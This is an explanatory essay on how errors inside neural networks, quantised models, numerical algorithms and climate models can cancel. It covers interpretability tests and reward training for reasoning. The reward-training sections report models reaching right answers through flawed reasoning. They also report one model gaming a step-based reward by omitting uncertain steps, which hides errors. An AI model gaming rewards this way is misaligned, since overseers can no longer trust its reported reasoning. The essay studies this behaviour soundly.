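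### Reading contributions directly

The simplest tool, direct logit attribution, produces tables like the one above and requires only one run of the model. It measures each part's direct effect, the amount it adds to the score while every other part's output stays the same.

The direct effect can make a part look too important. If B always erases nine tenths of what A writes, A's direct effect of +6.0 adds only +0.6 overall. It can also make a part look irrelevant when that part supplies information to later layers but adds nothing directly to either token's score. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) tested the method on transformers that find formulas to fit data. The method consistently selected more components than methods that intervene on the network, including many that the task didn't need, and the cut-off for including a component was arbitrary.

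### Ablation

Ablation measures a part's total effect by removing its output and letting the change spread through the rest of the network. Researchers replace the output with zeros, with its average, or with the part's output on unrelated text (resample ablation). Two networks that share the contributions in the table can respond very differently when an evaluator replaces A's output with zeros:

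| | B does not depend on A | B erases 90% of what A writes |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before ablation | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| B's contribution after ablation | −5.5 | −0.1 |
| Margin after ablation | −5.7 | −0.3 |
| Total effect of removing A | −6.0 | −0.6 |

In the network on the right, ablation makes A look almost unimportant, even though A makes the largest direct contribution to the right answer. Ablating B raises the margin to +5.8 in both networks, which makes B look harmful, but the evaluator has tested only a question on which B contributes against the right answer.

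Comparing single and joint ablations can show that parts depend on one another. *Accordion* (2026) studied a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time increased the model's prediction loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by a total of 24.65 millinats per token, but removing all three together increased it by only 8.07. For four sets of adjacent layers, the joint increase was 15–33% of the sum of the separate increases. For layers spaced four apart, it was 96–103%.

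The totals fit two explanations. Neighbouring layers may partly offset one another, so that removing only one leaves the others unbalanced. Or they may form a chain, so that removing any one loses most of the benefit.

### Swapping in activations from another run

Activation patching replaces part of the stream with its value from a different run. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a test with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which gives Paris, and "The Colosseum is in", which gives Rome. The evaluator runs both, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation, or internal value, from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards Paris, that activation was enough to produce the change in this context. Patching is more specific than ablation because the two prompts differ only in the fact of interest.

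Offsetting components also distort the effects measured by activation patching. If component B erases 90% of what component A writes, patching A shows only the remaining 10% of its effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard estimate for one component also includes interaction effects, which depend on the states of other components. These effects grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations, and are negligible when the model's response between the two is nearly linear. Patching two suspected components separately and then together can reveal an interaction, as in the two-by-two test for subsystems.

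Some faster methods estimate a patch's effect from the slope of the output (the gradient) instead of running the patch. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that these estimates can miss important parts. Attention takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. If two tokens both supply a value of 4, the average is 4 whether the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.2 and 0.8. The slope with respect to the attention scores is therefore zero, so changing a token's score appears to have no effect even though the model relies on the value that token supplies.

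### The discovery of self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that layers with a large direct effect often had a small total effect. They had expected the opposite, because removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it. They studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they measured every layer's direct effect on the most likely next token. They then ablated each layer in turn, replacing its activations with those from 15 other prompts, and measured the direct effects again.

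In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew its severed heads. They also found that late MLP layers often lowered the score of the leading token. Ablating an attention layer that promoted the token made these MLP layers lower its score less.

Both responses made up for part of the lost score. Together they restored about 70% of it at the middle layers, where they were strongest. An ablation there that removed a contribution of 2.0 would reduce the token's logit by only about 0.6. For layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the removed direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance, and almost all the compensation came from MLP layers lowering the token's logit less.

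Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether this happened on ordinary text and with smaller ablations. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from The Pile, its training dataset, and ablated one attention head at a time. A head is one of several units within an attention layer. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

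Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablation removes all of that contribution but lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has offset 60% of the removed contribution.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, but it was partial and noisy. When they removed the same head, the repair could be far smaller than the loss on one token and larger than the loss on another. When the repair was larger, removing the head improved the prediction. They doubted that a single mechanism explained self-repair and described two contributors.

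One cause of this offsetting is the scaling factor σ. Suppose the contributions to a token's logit total 20 before scaling, including 1 from the head, and σ is 2, so the logit is 10. If σ stayed at 2, removing the head would reduce the logit to 19/2 = 9.5. But if the ablation also shortens the stream so that σ falls to 1.95, the logit is about 9.74, which is about half the loss, even though no other part has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

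The other contributor is a small set of MLP neurons that normally oppose the head. If a head adds x to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in a layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Rushing and Nanda checked which neurons did this in a smaller model and found that they differed from prompt to prompt.

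### What later research has changed

More recent studies confirm that networks compensate for ablations, and not only in language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in a vision model with random disturbances of the same size and position. The model's compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance. The amount of compensation can also change with training. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair of one head increased steadily as researchers trained the model further on the same task, until its behaviour changed abruptly.

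The main dispute is whether other parts of a network start compensating when one part is ablated, or were already opposing that part and stop when it is removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the margin between the right and wrong verdict. They varied the strength, or "dose", of these neurons' signal instead of deleting it. A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives each neuron the value it has for the opposite statement.

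In the Canberra example, if B subtracts 90% of A's signal plus another 0.1, its contribution is −0.1 − 5.4λ, where λ is the dose applied to A. As the dose falls from 1 to 0 to −1, B's contribution rises in a straight line from −5.5 to −0.1 to +5.3. If B were a backup that switched on only after losing A's signal, its contribution would stay constant until the signal became weak enough, then jump. Deleting A tests only one dose, so it can't distinguish the two patterns.

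Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later neurons and similar components that the signal could reach, and in 68 of them the contribution changed with dose at a reliable slope. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at doses of 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. If the opposition is already present in normal use, a late neuron that seems to compensate for an ablation may only be opposing the signal less than usual.

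The scaling factor explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. Rushing and Nanda's figure was 30%, but the two aren't directly comparable, because swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the stream as removing a head does. Ahmad and colleagues tested one task at one position in the text, and had chosen components that visibly promote or suppress words about truth. In a second task, where GPT-2 Small has to identify which person in a sentence receives something, seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

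Other evidence suggests that some backups do become active after an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find components that have little effect while the main heads are present but a large effect once those heads are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that as researchers removed ten of Pythia-410M's retrieval heads one by one, backup heads contributed more and heads that normally suppress copied tokens suppressed them less, so one mechanism probably doesn't explain all self-repair. Cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads to the backups didn't reproduce the backups' response, so that response must also depend on other routes.

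### Compensation in tests and in normal use

In the Hydra effect experiments, researchers ablate one layer and a later layer compensates. Compared with an undisturbed run, the ablated layer's output is too low and the later layer's is too high, so the two differences partly cancel. But the first difference exists only because of the ablation, so the effect doesn't show that the model's right answers in normal use depend on cancelling errors.

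The opposition from late MLP layers is different because it occurs in every ordinary run. McGrath and colleagues measured it before ablating anything, and Ahmad and colleagues' results suggest that it is a stable feature of the weights. These experiments show that contributions oppose each other in normal use, but not that any of them are errors, because there is no independent standard for what either side should contribute.

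### Errors in compressed networks

Compressing a model provides a standard for measuring errors inside it. Engineers often save memory by storing a model's weights with fewer digits, a process called quantisation. The rounding disturbs every layer on every question, and researchers can compare each layer's output with the original model's, although the original's answer may itself be wrong. Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, similarly studied hardware faults in small networks by comparing each faulty network with a fault-free one. Single faults often had a noticeable effect, and retraining the network around a fault reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

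Engineers can deliberately make rounding errors cancel by adjusting other weights. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs using weights of 0.34 and 0.53, and the compressed format stores only one decimal place. Rounding each weight separately gives 0.3 and 0.5. If the two inputs are usually equal, it is better to add the 0.04 lost from the first weight to the second, which makes it 0.57 and rounds to 0.6.

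| Inputs | Original output | Weights rounded separately | Second weight adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 and −10 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

The adjustment moves the second weight further from its original value. When the inputs are equal, the two rounding errors offset each other, and the output error falls from 0.7 to 0.3. When the inputs have opposite signs, the rounding errors add up, and the output error grows from 0.1 to 1.1.

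GPTQ, a widely used compression method, makes such adjustments across whole layers, using sample text to estimate which inputs tend to vary together. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs* (2025) classifies it as compensation-based and reports that it was robust across model designs and at low precision.

Errors can also offset each other between layers. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, compressed the weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits and compared its stream with the original model's at each of its 64 layers. If e is the error a layer inherits and u is the error in what it adds, both lists of numbers, then

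|e + u|² = |e|² + |u|² + 2e·u.

The last term is negative when the new error points against the inherited one. Suppose the inherited error has length 3 and the new one length 2. If they are at right angles, the total squared error is 9 + 4 = 13. If the last term is −2, the total is 11, so the opposition cancels half of the 4 that the new error would otherwise have added.

Chen and colleagues found that opposing contributions cancelled 50.2% of the increase in error from rounding the weights over the first 48 layers of Qwen3-32B. When the error was measured relative to the size of the residual stream, the cancelled share was 63.4% over all 64 layers. In a network with the same design but random weights, there was almost no opposition and the final error was 5.5 times larger, even though rounding had changed the weights by a similar proportion.

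Chen and colleagues then tested whether the opposition limited the error. In layers 17 to 48, they turned each new error at right angles to the inherited error without changing its size, which made the final error 2.94 times larger relative to the stream. Reversing the new errors that opposed the inherited error made the final error 8.41 times larger.

The opposition came almost entirely from how each layer responded to the inherited error. Rounding the layer's own weights caused less than 0.1% of it. If we judge a layer by what it should produce from the input it receives, as with the braking module, most of the opposition is the layer damping an inherited error rather than adding a second one. This is closer to partial correction than to cancellation. The adjusted weights in the earlier example are a much clearer case of cancelled errors.

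Some of the error reaches the end of the network, where the output stage absorbs most of it. Chen and colleagues found that the final stream had rotated by about 12.5 degrees, but its angle to a token's weights, which determine that token's score, had changed by only 0.16 degrees on average. The scores of the most likely tokens were the most stable. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 0.43 percentage points, though more individual answers may have changed than that average shows. A right answer from the compressed model may therefore depend on damping, absorption and deliberately offset weights together.

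In calculating these averages, Chen and colleagues excluded about 0.28% of positions in the text, where errors became extreme and sometimes caused the output to fail. They also studied one token at a time, so their results don't show how errors build up over a long answer.

Some compressed networks limit errors less well. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the error each layer passes on from the error it adds. Smaller Qwen3 models amplified inherited errors throughout their middle layers, while larger ones mostly preserved or slightly reduced them. Small differences compound over many layers. An error that grows by 5% at each of 20 layers becomes 2.65 times as large, while one that shrinks by 2% at each layer ends up a third smaller.

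*LoopQuant* (2026) found a more serious problem in models that reuse the same layers several times. With conventional compression of both weights and activations, errors accumulated and spiked periodically. In one case, the error was more than 1.2 times the size of the original signal over several layers.

Researchers disagree about whether compressing a layer should account for errors from earlier layers. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) argues that adjusting each layer on the output of the already compressed layers lets it compensate for their errors. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs* argues that the same practice makes another method, OmniQuant, fail on some models, because once the earlier outputs are bad enough, each layer learns to fit bad data. Both could be right, since a layer can compensate for an earlier error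 only if its input still contains enough of the original information.

### What an evaluator can claim without a reference

For most layers of an uncompressed network, no specification, trusted model or earlier version defines what the layer should add, so calling its output an error has no clear meaning. An evaluator can still identify errors in the final answer and find parts of the network that contribute to them. *RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines an "error circuit" as a small set of units whose suppression corrects a model's failures while leaving its right answers mostly intact. In one model, such a circuit made up 1.4% of the units searched, and retraining only those units raised accuracy on a set of failed mathematics problems from 6.0% to 75.5%. Because this method starts from wrong answers, it won't find errors that cancel out and leave the answer right.

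Without a reference, an evaluator can claim that a right answer depends on a balance between particular parts, and can test how stable that balance is. In the Canberra example, weakening A by a third reduces its contribution from 6.0 to 4.0. If B doesn't depend on A, the margin falls to −1.7 and the answer changes to Sydney. If B erases 90% of what A writes, B's contribution shrinks to −3.7, the margin is +0.1, and the answer is still Canberra. The evaluator can report which result occurred on which questions without deciding whether A or B was ever wrong.

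## Why errors cancel and whether the cause will last

Errors that cancel consistently on today's questions may not cancel on the next ones. Whether they do depends on what makes them cancel, so applying the working standard for reliable capability includes asking about that cause. The main possible causes are coincidence, selection based on the final result, and design.

### Coincidence, selection and design

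When errors cancel by coincidence, nothing connects them. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6 in each number. This divides both 16 and 64 by 16, so the errors cancel in the fraction. Crossing out the 2s in 12/24 divides 12 by 12 but 24 by 6, which gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. Success by coincidence is no evidence about the next case. The lucky car has a 1 in 11 chance of a correct distance on every reading, however many it has just got right.

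Selection means trying variations and keeping those with good final results, whatever internal steps produced them. Suppose a technician who has never seen the estimator's readings turns a dial on the braking module until the car stops in the right place. The dial ends up at 1.11, and the errors cancel. They will probably keep cancelling in conditions like those of the test track, but the technician can't tell which conditions matter.

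When errors cancel by design, someone has deliberately offset a known error or proved that two errors must cancel. An engineer who measured the estimator's factor as 0.9 would also set the dial to 1.11 but, unlike the technician, would know when the setting has to change.

### How training on final results can produce cancellation

Training a neural network is a form of selection. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts each part in the direction that reduces a loss, which is a measure of how wrong the output is. Suppose a system has two parts with errors e₁ and e₂, the output error is their sum, and the loss is

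loss = (e₁ + e₂)².

The slope of this loss is 2(e₁ + e₂) for both parts, so each step changes both errors by the same amount. With errors of −5 and +3, and steps of 0.1 times the slope, training goes as follows:

| | e₁ | e₂ | Output error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −5 | +3 | −2 | 4 |
| After one step | −4.6 | +3.4 | −1.2 | 1.44 |
| After two steps | −4.36 | +3.64 | −0.72 | 0.52 |
| End | −4 | +4 | 0 | 0 |

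Training stops at −4 and +4 because the loss is zero wherever the errors sum to zero. It has made the second part worse, increasing its error from 3 to 4. Nobody intended the errors to cancel, but the cancellation isn't a coincidence, since training from almost any other starting point would also lead to a cancelling pair.

Adding a penalty on each error removes this freedom:

loss = (e₁ + e₂)² + λ(e₁² + e₂²).

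For any λ above zero, the only minimum is where both errors are zero, but training with a weak penalty approaches it slowly. With λ = 0.1 and the same step size, the output error after ten steps is less than 0.01, but the two errors are still about −3.3 and +3.3. An engineer who stopped training once the outputs looked right would leave most of the cancellation in place. The penalty also requires a reference for each part, which is often unavailable inside a neural network.

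More varied training cases can have the same effect as a penalty. If the output error is e₁ + e₂ in some cases and 2e₁ + e₂ in others, every output is right only when e₁ and e₂ are both zero. Selection on final results therefore leaves less room for cancellation when the results depend on the parts in many different ways. It would take experiments to find out whether ordinary training problems are varied enough to have this effect on a language model's reasoning.

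### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of training on a natural-language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems in several ways. Human raters then checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each version for major mistakes.

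| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on answers | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |

Rewarding only answers produced nearly the same accuracy as imitating full solutions, but more reasoning errors behind the correct answers (19.8% versus 11.4%). The lower end of each range counts an error only if both raters agreed, and the upper end counts it if either did. The ranges overlap widely, so the difference is only suggestive.

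A reward model is a second model that scores solutions, and the third row shows that training it on answers alone was no disadvantage. Uesato and colleagues found that its scores agreed more often with human judgements of the steps (85%) than with the answer labels it was trained on (77%). They suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer, but they warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

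Some of the reasoning errors did not involve cancellation. One solution includes the nonsensical sentence "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", but its numbers are all correct, with 6 masks used each day and 12 in two days.

### Whether rewarding answers also improves reasoning

Many developers now train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of solutions to a problem, and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the solutions with right answers more likely and the others less likely, rewarding or penalizing all the steps in a solution equally. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by a version of Qwen3-8B and found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct.

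Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this training improves reasoning anyway. Let p be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. A common training method scores each solution by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the standard deviation σ. In a large group, the average scores are

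sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ.

As long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning (α > β), sound reasoning has a positive average score and unsound reasoning a negative one, so training increases the share of sound solutions. For example, suppose 30% of solutions are sound (p = 0.3), and sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9) and unsound ones 20% of the time (β = 0.2). Then 41% of all answers are right, the standard deviation σ is about 0.49, and the average score is +1.00 for sound solutions and −0.43 for unsound ones.

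But these averages can hide a flawed method that usually works, such as one whose errors cancel on every training problem. Suppose a tenth of all solutions use an unsound shortcut that gives the right answer 95% of the time, while the other unsound solutions are right only 7.5% of the time. Unsound reasoning is still right 20% of the time overall, so the theorem's condition holds. But the shortcut's average score is +1.10, compared with +1.00 for sound reasoning, so training will favour the shortcut more strongly. As the other unsound solutions disappear, the shortcut makes up more of the unsound solutions that remain, and β rises until the condition fails. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

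Their experiments compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on answers. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one of up to 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning, as judged by a smaller model. The trained version did better on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every number of attempts. The advantage was less apparent on two other mathematics benchmarks and absent on a third, which contained many physics problems. When they repeated the training themselves, the share of right answers that had sound reasoning rose steadily. But even after the model had learned to answer almost all of the easier training problems correctly, a substantial share of its right answers to them still had flawed reasoning.

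*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) also supports the optimistic view. In 7-billion-parameter models working on probability problems, training on answers generally reduced derivation, copying and arithmetic errors more than training on worked solutions did.

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found much less improvement in reasoning. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on answers, its accuracy rose, but about 30% of its correct solutions still contained flawed reasoning. This doesn't directly contradict the results for the 32-billion-parameter model, because the two teams used different models and judges. Both found that flawed reasoning can persist after accuracy improves.

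Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, report that training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on answers reduced visible errors in its steps, but they caution that steps can look coherent without forming a valid argument. Their largest improvement, from 0% to about 85% coherent solutions, is partly due to the scoring. It comes from problems that the untrained model got wrong, and they counted every wrong answer as incoherent, so the starting rate was 0% by definition. The language model that classified the errors also matched human labels only 57.8% of the time.

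Two other studies tested whether training changes how much the written steps affect the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at different points and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. After training that rewarded correct final answers, the influence of the reasoning had fallen in 19 of 40 tasks, and in 18 tasks it was close to zero. On tasks where the reasoning had little influence and was too vague to check, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well, so errors in such reasoning mostly do not affect the answer.

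In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted arithmetic errors in a 1-billion-parameter model's solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from the model's internal values at 13 stages of training. The model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the probes detected errors about equally well throughout. The training therefore doesn't seem to have given the model a clearer internal signal of its mistakes. The study covered only one small model with a small gain in accuracy, and a probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it.

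### What happens when training rewards the steps

Judging the steps as well as the answer usually helps. Pham and colleagues tested this on questions that models had to answer from supplied passages. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with a reward for the answer alone, then with an added reward for steps that the passages support. The percentages are faithfulness scores from a Qwen judge:

| Model size | Before training | Answer reward | Answer and step rewards |
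|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.7% | 63.6% | 74.6% |
| 4 billion | 77.3% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| 8 billion | 78.3% | 76.1% | 79.1% |

Rewarding only answers improved the answers in all three models but made the steps less faithful in the smallest and largest. Adding the step reward improved both the answers and the steps' faithfulness. Scores from a second judge, from the Gemma family, showed the same pattern. But the model that supplied the step reward was trained on labels from Qwen and Gemma judges, including the Qwen judge that measured the results, so some of the gain may come from learning what those judges score highly.

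Ding and colleagues used a simpler scheme that gives 1 for a correct solution, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer with flawed reasoning. Because training compares each solution with the group's average, it encourages solutions that score 0 while most attempts fail and discourages them once most succeed. The model can therefore learn from flawed solutions to hard problems early on, then moves away from them. The scheme lowered the share of flawed solutions and raised accuracy on three benchmarks.

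The same study tested an alternative reward that scored a solution by the proportion of steps that were correct before the first error. The model learned to write only high-confidence steps and skip the rest, so rewarding steps can hide errors instead of removing them.

Mang and colleagues trained a model by scoring each solution against a marking scheme written for that problem, which penalised unexplained jumps to the right answer. This model made 71% fewer such jumps than one trained on answers alone. The researchers had earlier sorted 131 flaws found in correctly answered problems from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on answers. Of these, 22 were numerical coincidences like the one in 16/64, and 21 were unexplained jumps. When the model had to answer without working, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems with unexplained jumps, compared with 63%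 for other flaws. This suggests that the model had often memorised the answer. Numerical coincidence is the category closest to cancellation, so cancelling errors were probably a minority of the flaws even in this model.

### Cancellation guaranteed by a theorem

Errors can also cancel by mathematical necessity. William Kahan, a pioneer of computer arithmetic, devised a method for computing (eˣ − 1)/x when x is close to zero. Nicholas Higham explains it in his textbook *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms*. The obvious method, which is to compute eˣ, subtract 1 and divide by x, is inaccurate because eˣ is then so close to 1 that a computer that keeps about seven digits loses most of the difference when it rounds.

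Kahan's method computes y = eˣ, rounds it as usual, and then divides y − 1 by log y instead of by x. In exact arithmetic log y equals x, so the change looks pointless. Higham's example uses x = 9 × 10⁻⁸, where the numerator and denominator should both be about 9.0 × 10⁻⁸. Rounding y makes both of them about 11.9 × 10⁻⁸, which is 32% too large. Correcting them separately gives the signature of cancellation:

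| | Denominator as computed | Denominator corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator as computed | 1.00000006 | 1.32454766 |
| Numerator corrected | 0.755 | 1.00000005 |

The obvious method gives the top right result. A programmer who noticed that log y was 32% too large and replaced it with x would ruin the answer.

The errors match because both come from the same rounded y. The method in effect computes the function almost exactly for a slightly different x, and near zero the function is so flat that this difference hardly changes the result. Higham shows that for small x the relative error is at most about 3.5 times the largest relative error from a single rounding.

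The guarantee holds only if the computer's exponential and logarithm functions are accurate to about one rounding error, its basic arithmetic follows the usual rounding rules, and both parts of the fraction use the same rounded y. The program must also return 1 when y rounds to exactly 1, since it would otherwise divide zero by zero. Under these conditions, the errors cancel even for inputs nobody has tested, which a record of past successes could not establish. In the 16/64 example, the numerator and denominator are also wrong by the same factor, but no theorem links the two errors.

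### Whether exact cancellation is improbable

Some researchers who infer causes from statistics have a general reason to doubt that effects cancel. Suppose X affects Y directly with strength a, and also through M, with strength b from X to M and c from M to Y. In a simple linear model, the total effect is a + bc. If a happens to equal −bc, X and Y are uncorrelated even though X affects Y in two ways. The *faithfulness* assumption rules out such cancellation, so when two variables are statistically independent, the causal structure explains why.

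Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines defended the assumption for linear models in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* by proving that the combinations of strengths that cancel exactly have zero volume among all possible combinations. If the strengths were drawn at random from a smooth distribution, exact cancellation would have zero probability.

The philosopher Holly Andersen replied in a 2013 paper, *When to Expect Violations of Causal Faithfulness and Why It Matters*, that many systems don't get their strengths at random. Evolved organisms have mechanisms that maintain an equilibrium and are likely to make effects cancel. Similarly, cold weather lowers the temperature in a heated house directly but also raises it by making the thermostat turn up the heating. If the heating is good enough, the indoor temperature is almost unrelated to the weather. Andersen adds that even inexact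 cancellation can mislead researchers, because a small remaining effect may be undetectable in their data.

The gradient-descent example supports her point. The pairs of errors that sum to zero form a line, which has zero area in the plane of all possible pairs, yet training ends on that line from every starting point. An argument that assumes random strengths therefore doesn't apply to a process that searches for cancellation.

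Andersen's argument shows where to expect cancellation, but not how long it will last. A thermostat restores the balance whenever the weather changes, so like the self-adjusting car, it corrects errors instead of cancelling them. Past selection alone doesn't create such a mechanism. If −4 changes to −3 after training stops, nothing moves the matching +4 to +3.

### The no-coincidence principle

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, works with a related idea called the no-coincidence principle. Under this principle, any property of a mathematical object that would otherwise be an outrageous coincidence has a reason. The principle builds on a remark by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Center, described a precise version in the 2025 post *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

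Neyman considers reversible circuits that map 3n bits to 3n bits, and asks about those in which no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and in a random circuit each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing such an output. With n = 5, we would expect 32 inputs to do so, and the chance that none does is about e⁻³², or one in 80 trillion. The conjecture is that every circuit with this property has a reasonably short explanation that a fixed, efficient program can check, whereas at least 99% of random circuits have no explanation that passes the check.

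A long record of matching errors needs an explanation. If two errors had only a 1 in 11 chance of matching, a thousand matches in a row would be far too unlikely to be luck. An evaluator who saw this could reject coincidence and look for a shared source, a selection process or a design.

But the evaluator can't use the principle to determine which explanation is right or how far that explanation extends. The conjecture is unproven, and even if it is true, there may be explanations that no one can find. The conjecture also concerns properties that hold for every possible input, not regularities in a sample such as a thousand stops on dry roads. Searching through many systems makes striking records more likely, since among 1,331 lucky cars we should expect one to get three readings in a row right.

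### Climate models that match the past

Climate models show how selection can produce errors that cancel in past data but not in the future. Clouds and other small-scale processes are too fine for the models' grids, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas. They then tune the models by adjusting uncertain values until the results resemble observations.

In 2007, the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl examined why models that disagreed widely about how strongly the climate responds to a disturbance could all reproduce the warming of the twentieth century. He found that the more sensitive models generally used a smaller total disturbance. Much of the difference came from aerosols, tiny particles that mostly cool the planet and whose effect was uncertain. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square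 metre:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per unit of forcing | 0.5 °C | 1.0 °C |
| Past forcing from greenhouse gases | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Past forcing from aerosols | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Past warming | 1.0 °C | 1.0 °C |
| Future warming, with greenhouse forcing of 5 and no aerosols | 2.5 °C | 5.0 °C |

At most one of these models can have both values right, so at least one matches the past through cancelling errors. The match ends when greenhouse gases increase and the air becomes cleaner, because the aerosol error no longer offsets the sensitivity error. Kiehl's comparison shows a trade-off across models, but doesn't show that anyone chose aerosol values to hide an error in sensitivity. Modellers who keep only versions that fit the record could produce the same pattern unintentionally.

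Clouds are a more direct case, because satellites can measure the intermediate values. In 2012, Christine Nam and colleagues reported that many models had too few low clouds over the tropics, and that those they had were too bright. The two errors partly offset each other in total reflected sunlight. Suppose clouds really cover 30% of an area and reflect 40% of the light that hits them, while a model has 20% cover and 60% reflection. In both cases, clouds reflect 12% of the light reaching the area. If warming then removes 5 percentage points of cloud cover in each, the real clouds reflect 10% and the model's clouds 9%, so the model overstates the drop in reflected light by half.

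*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin et al., 2017) warns that tuning can conceal compensating errors and urges modelling groups to document what they tune and which observations they tune to. Without that record, an outsider can't tell whether a good match with past temperatures is a successful prediction or a result the modellers selected for.

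## Testing the system under new conditions and with replaced parts

When rain lowers the estimator's factor from 0.9 to 0.8, the fixed-offset car calculates that an obstacle 50 m away is 44.4 m away and brakes too early, while the self-adjusting car still calculates 50 m. The two cars calculate the same distances on dry roads, so an evaluator who looks only at final outputs has to test them in rain, or make some other change, to tell them apart.

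### Which changes a cancellation survives

The fixed-offset car's final distance is a × b × the true distance, where a is the estimator's factor and b is the braking module's multiplier, so it is correct when ab = 1. If new conditions change these to a′ and b′, the distance stays correct only if a′b′ = 1. With a′ = 0.8, the multiplier would have to rise to 1.25, and nothing in the car raises it. When errors add instead of multiplying, they still cancel only if the change in one is equal and opposite to the change in the other.

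The errors therefore still cancel after a change that affects neither of them, or one that shifts both by offsetting amounts. If only one error changes, the output changes too, though a small change may be harmless. If the car brakes acceptably whenever the distance it uses is within 3% of the true distance, the estimator's factor can drift between 0.873 and 0.927, and an engineer who knows those limits can monitor it.

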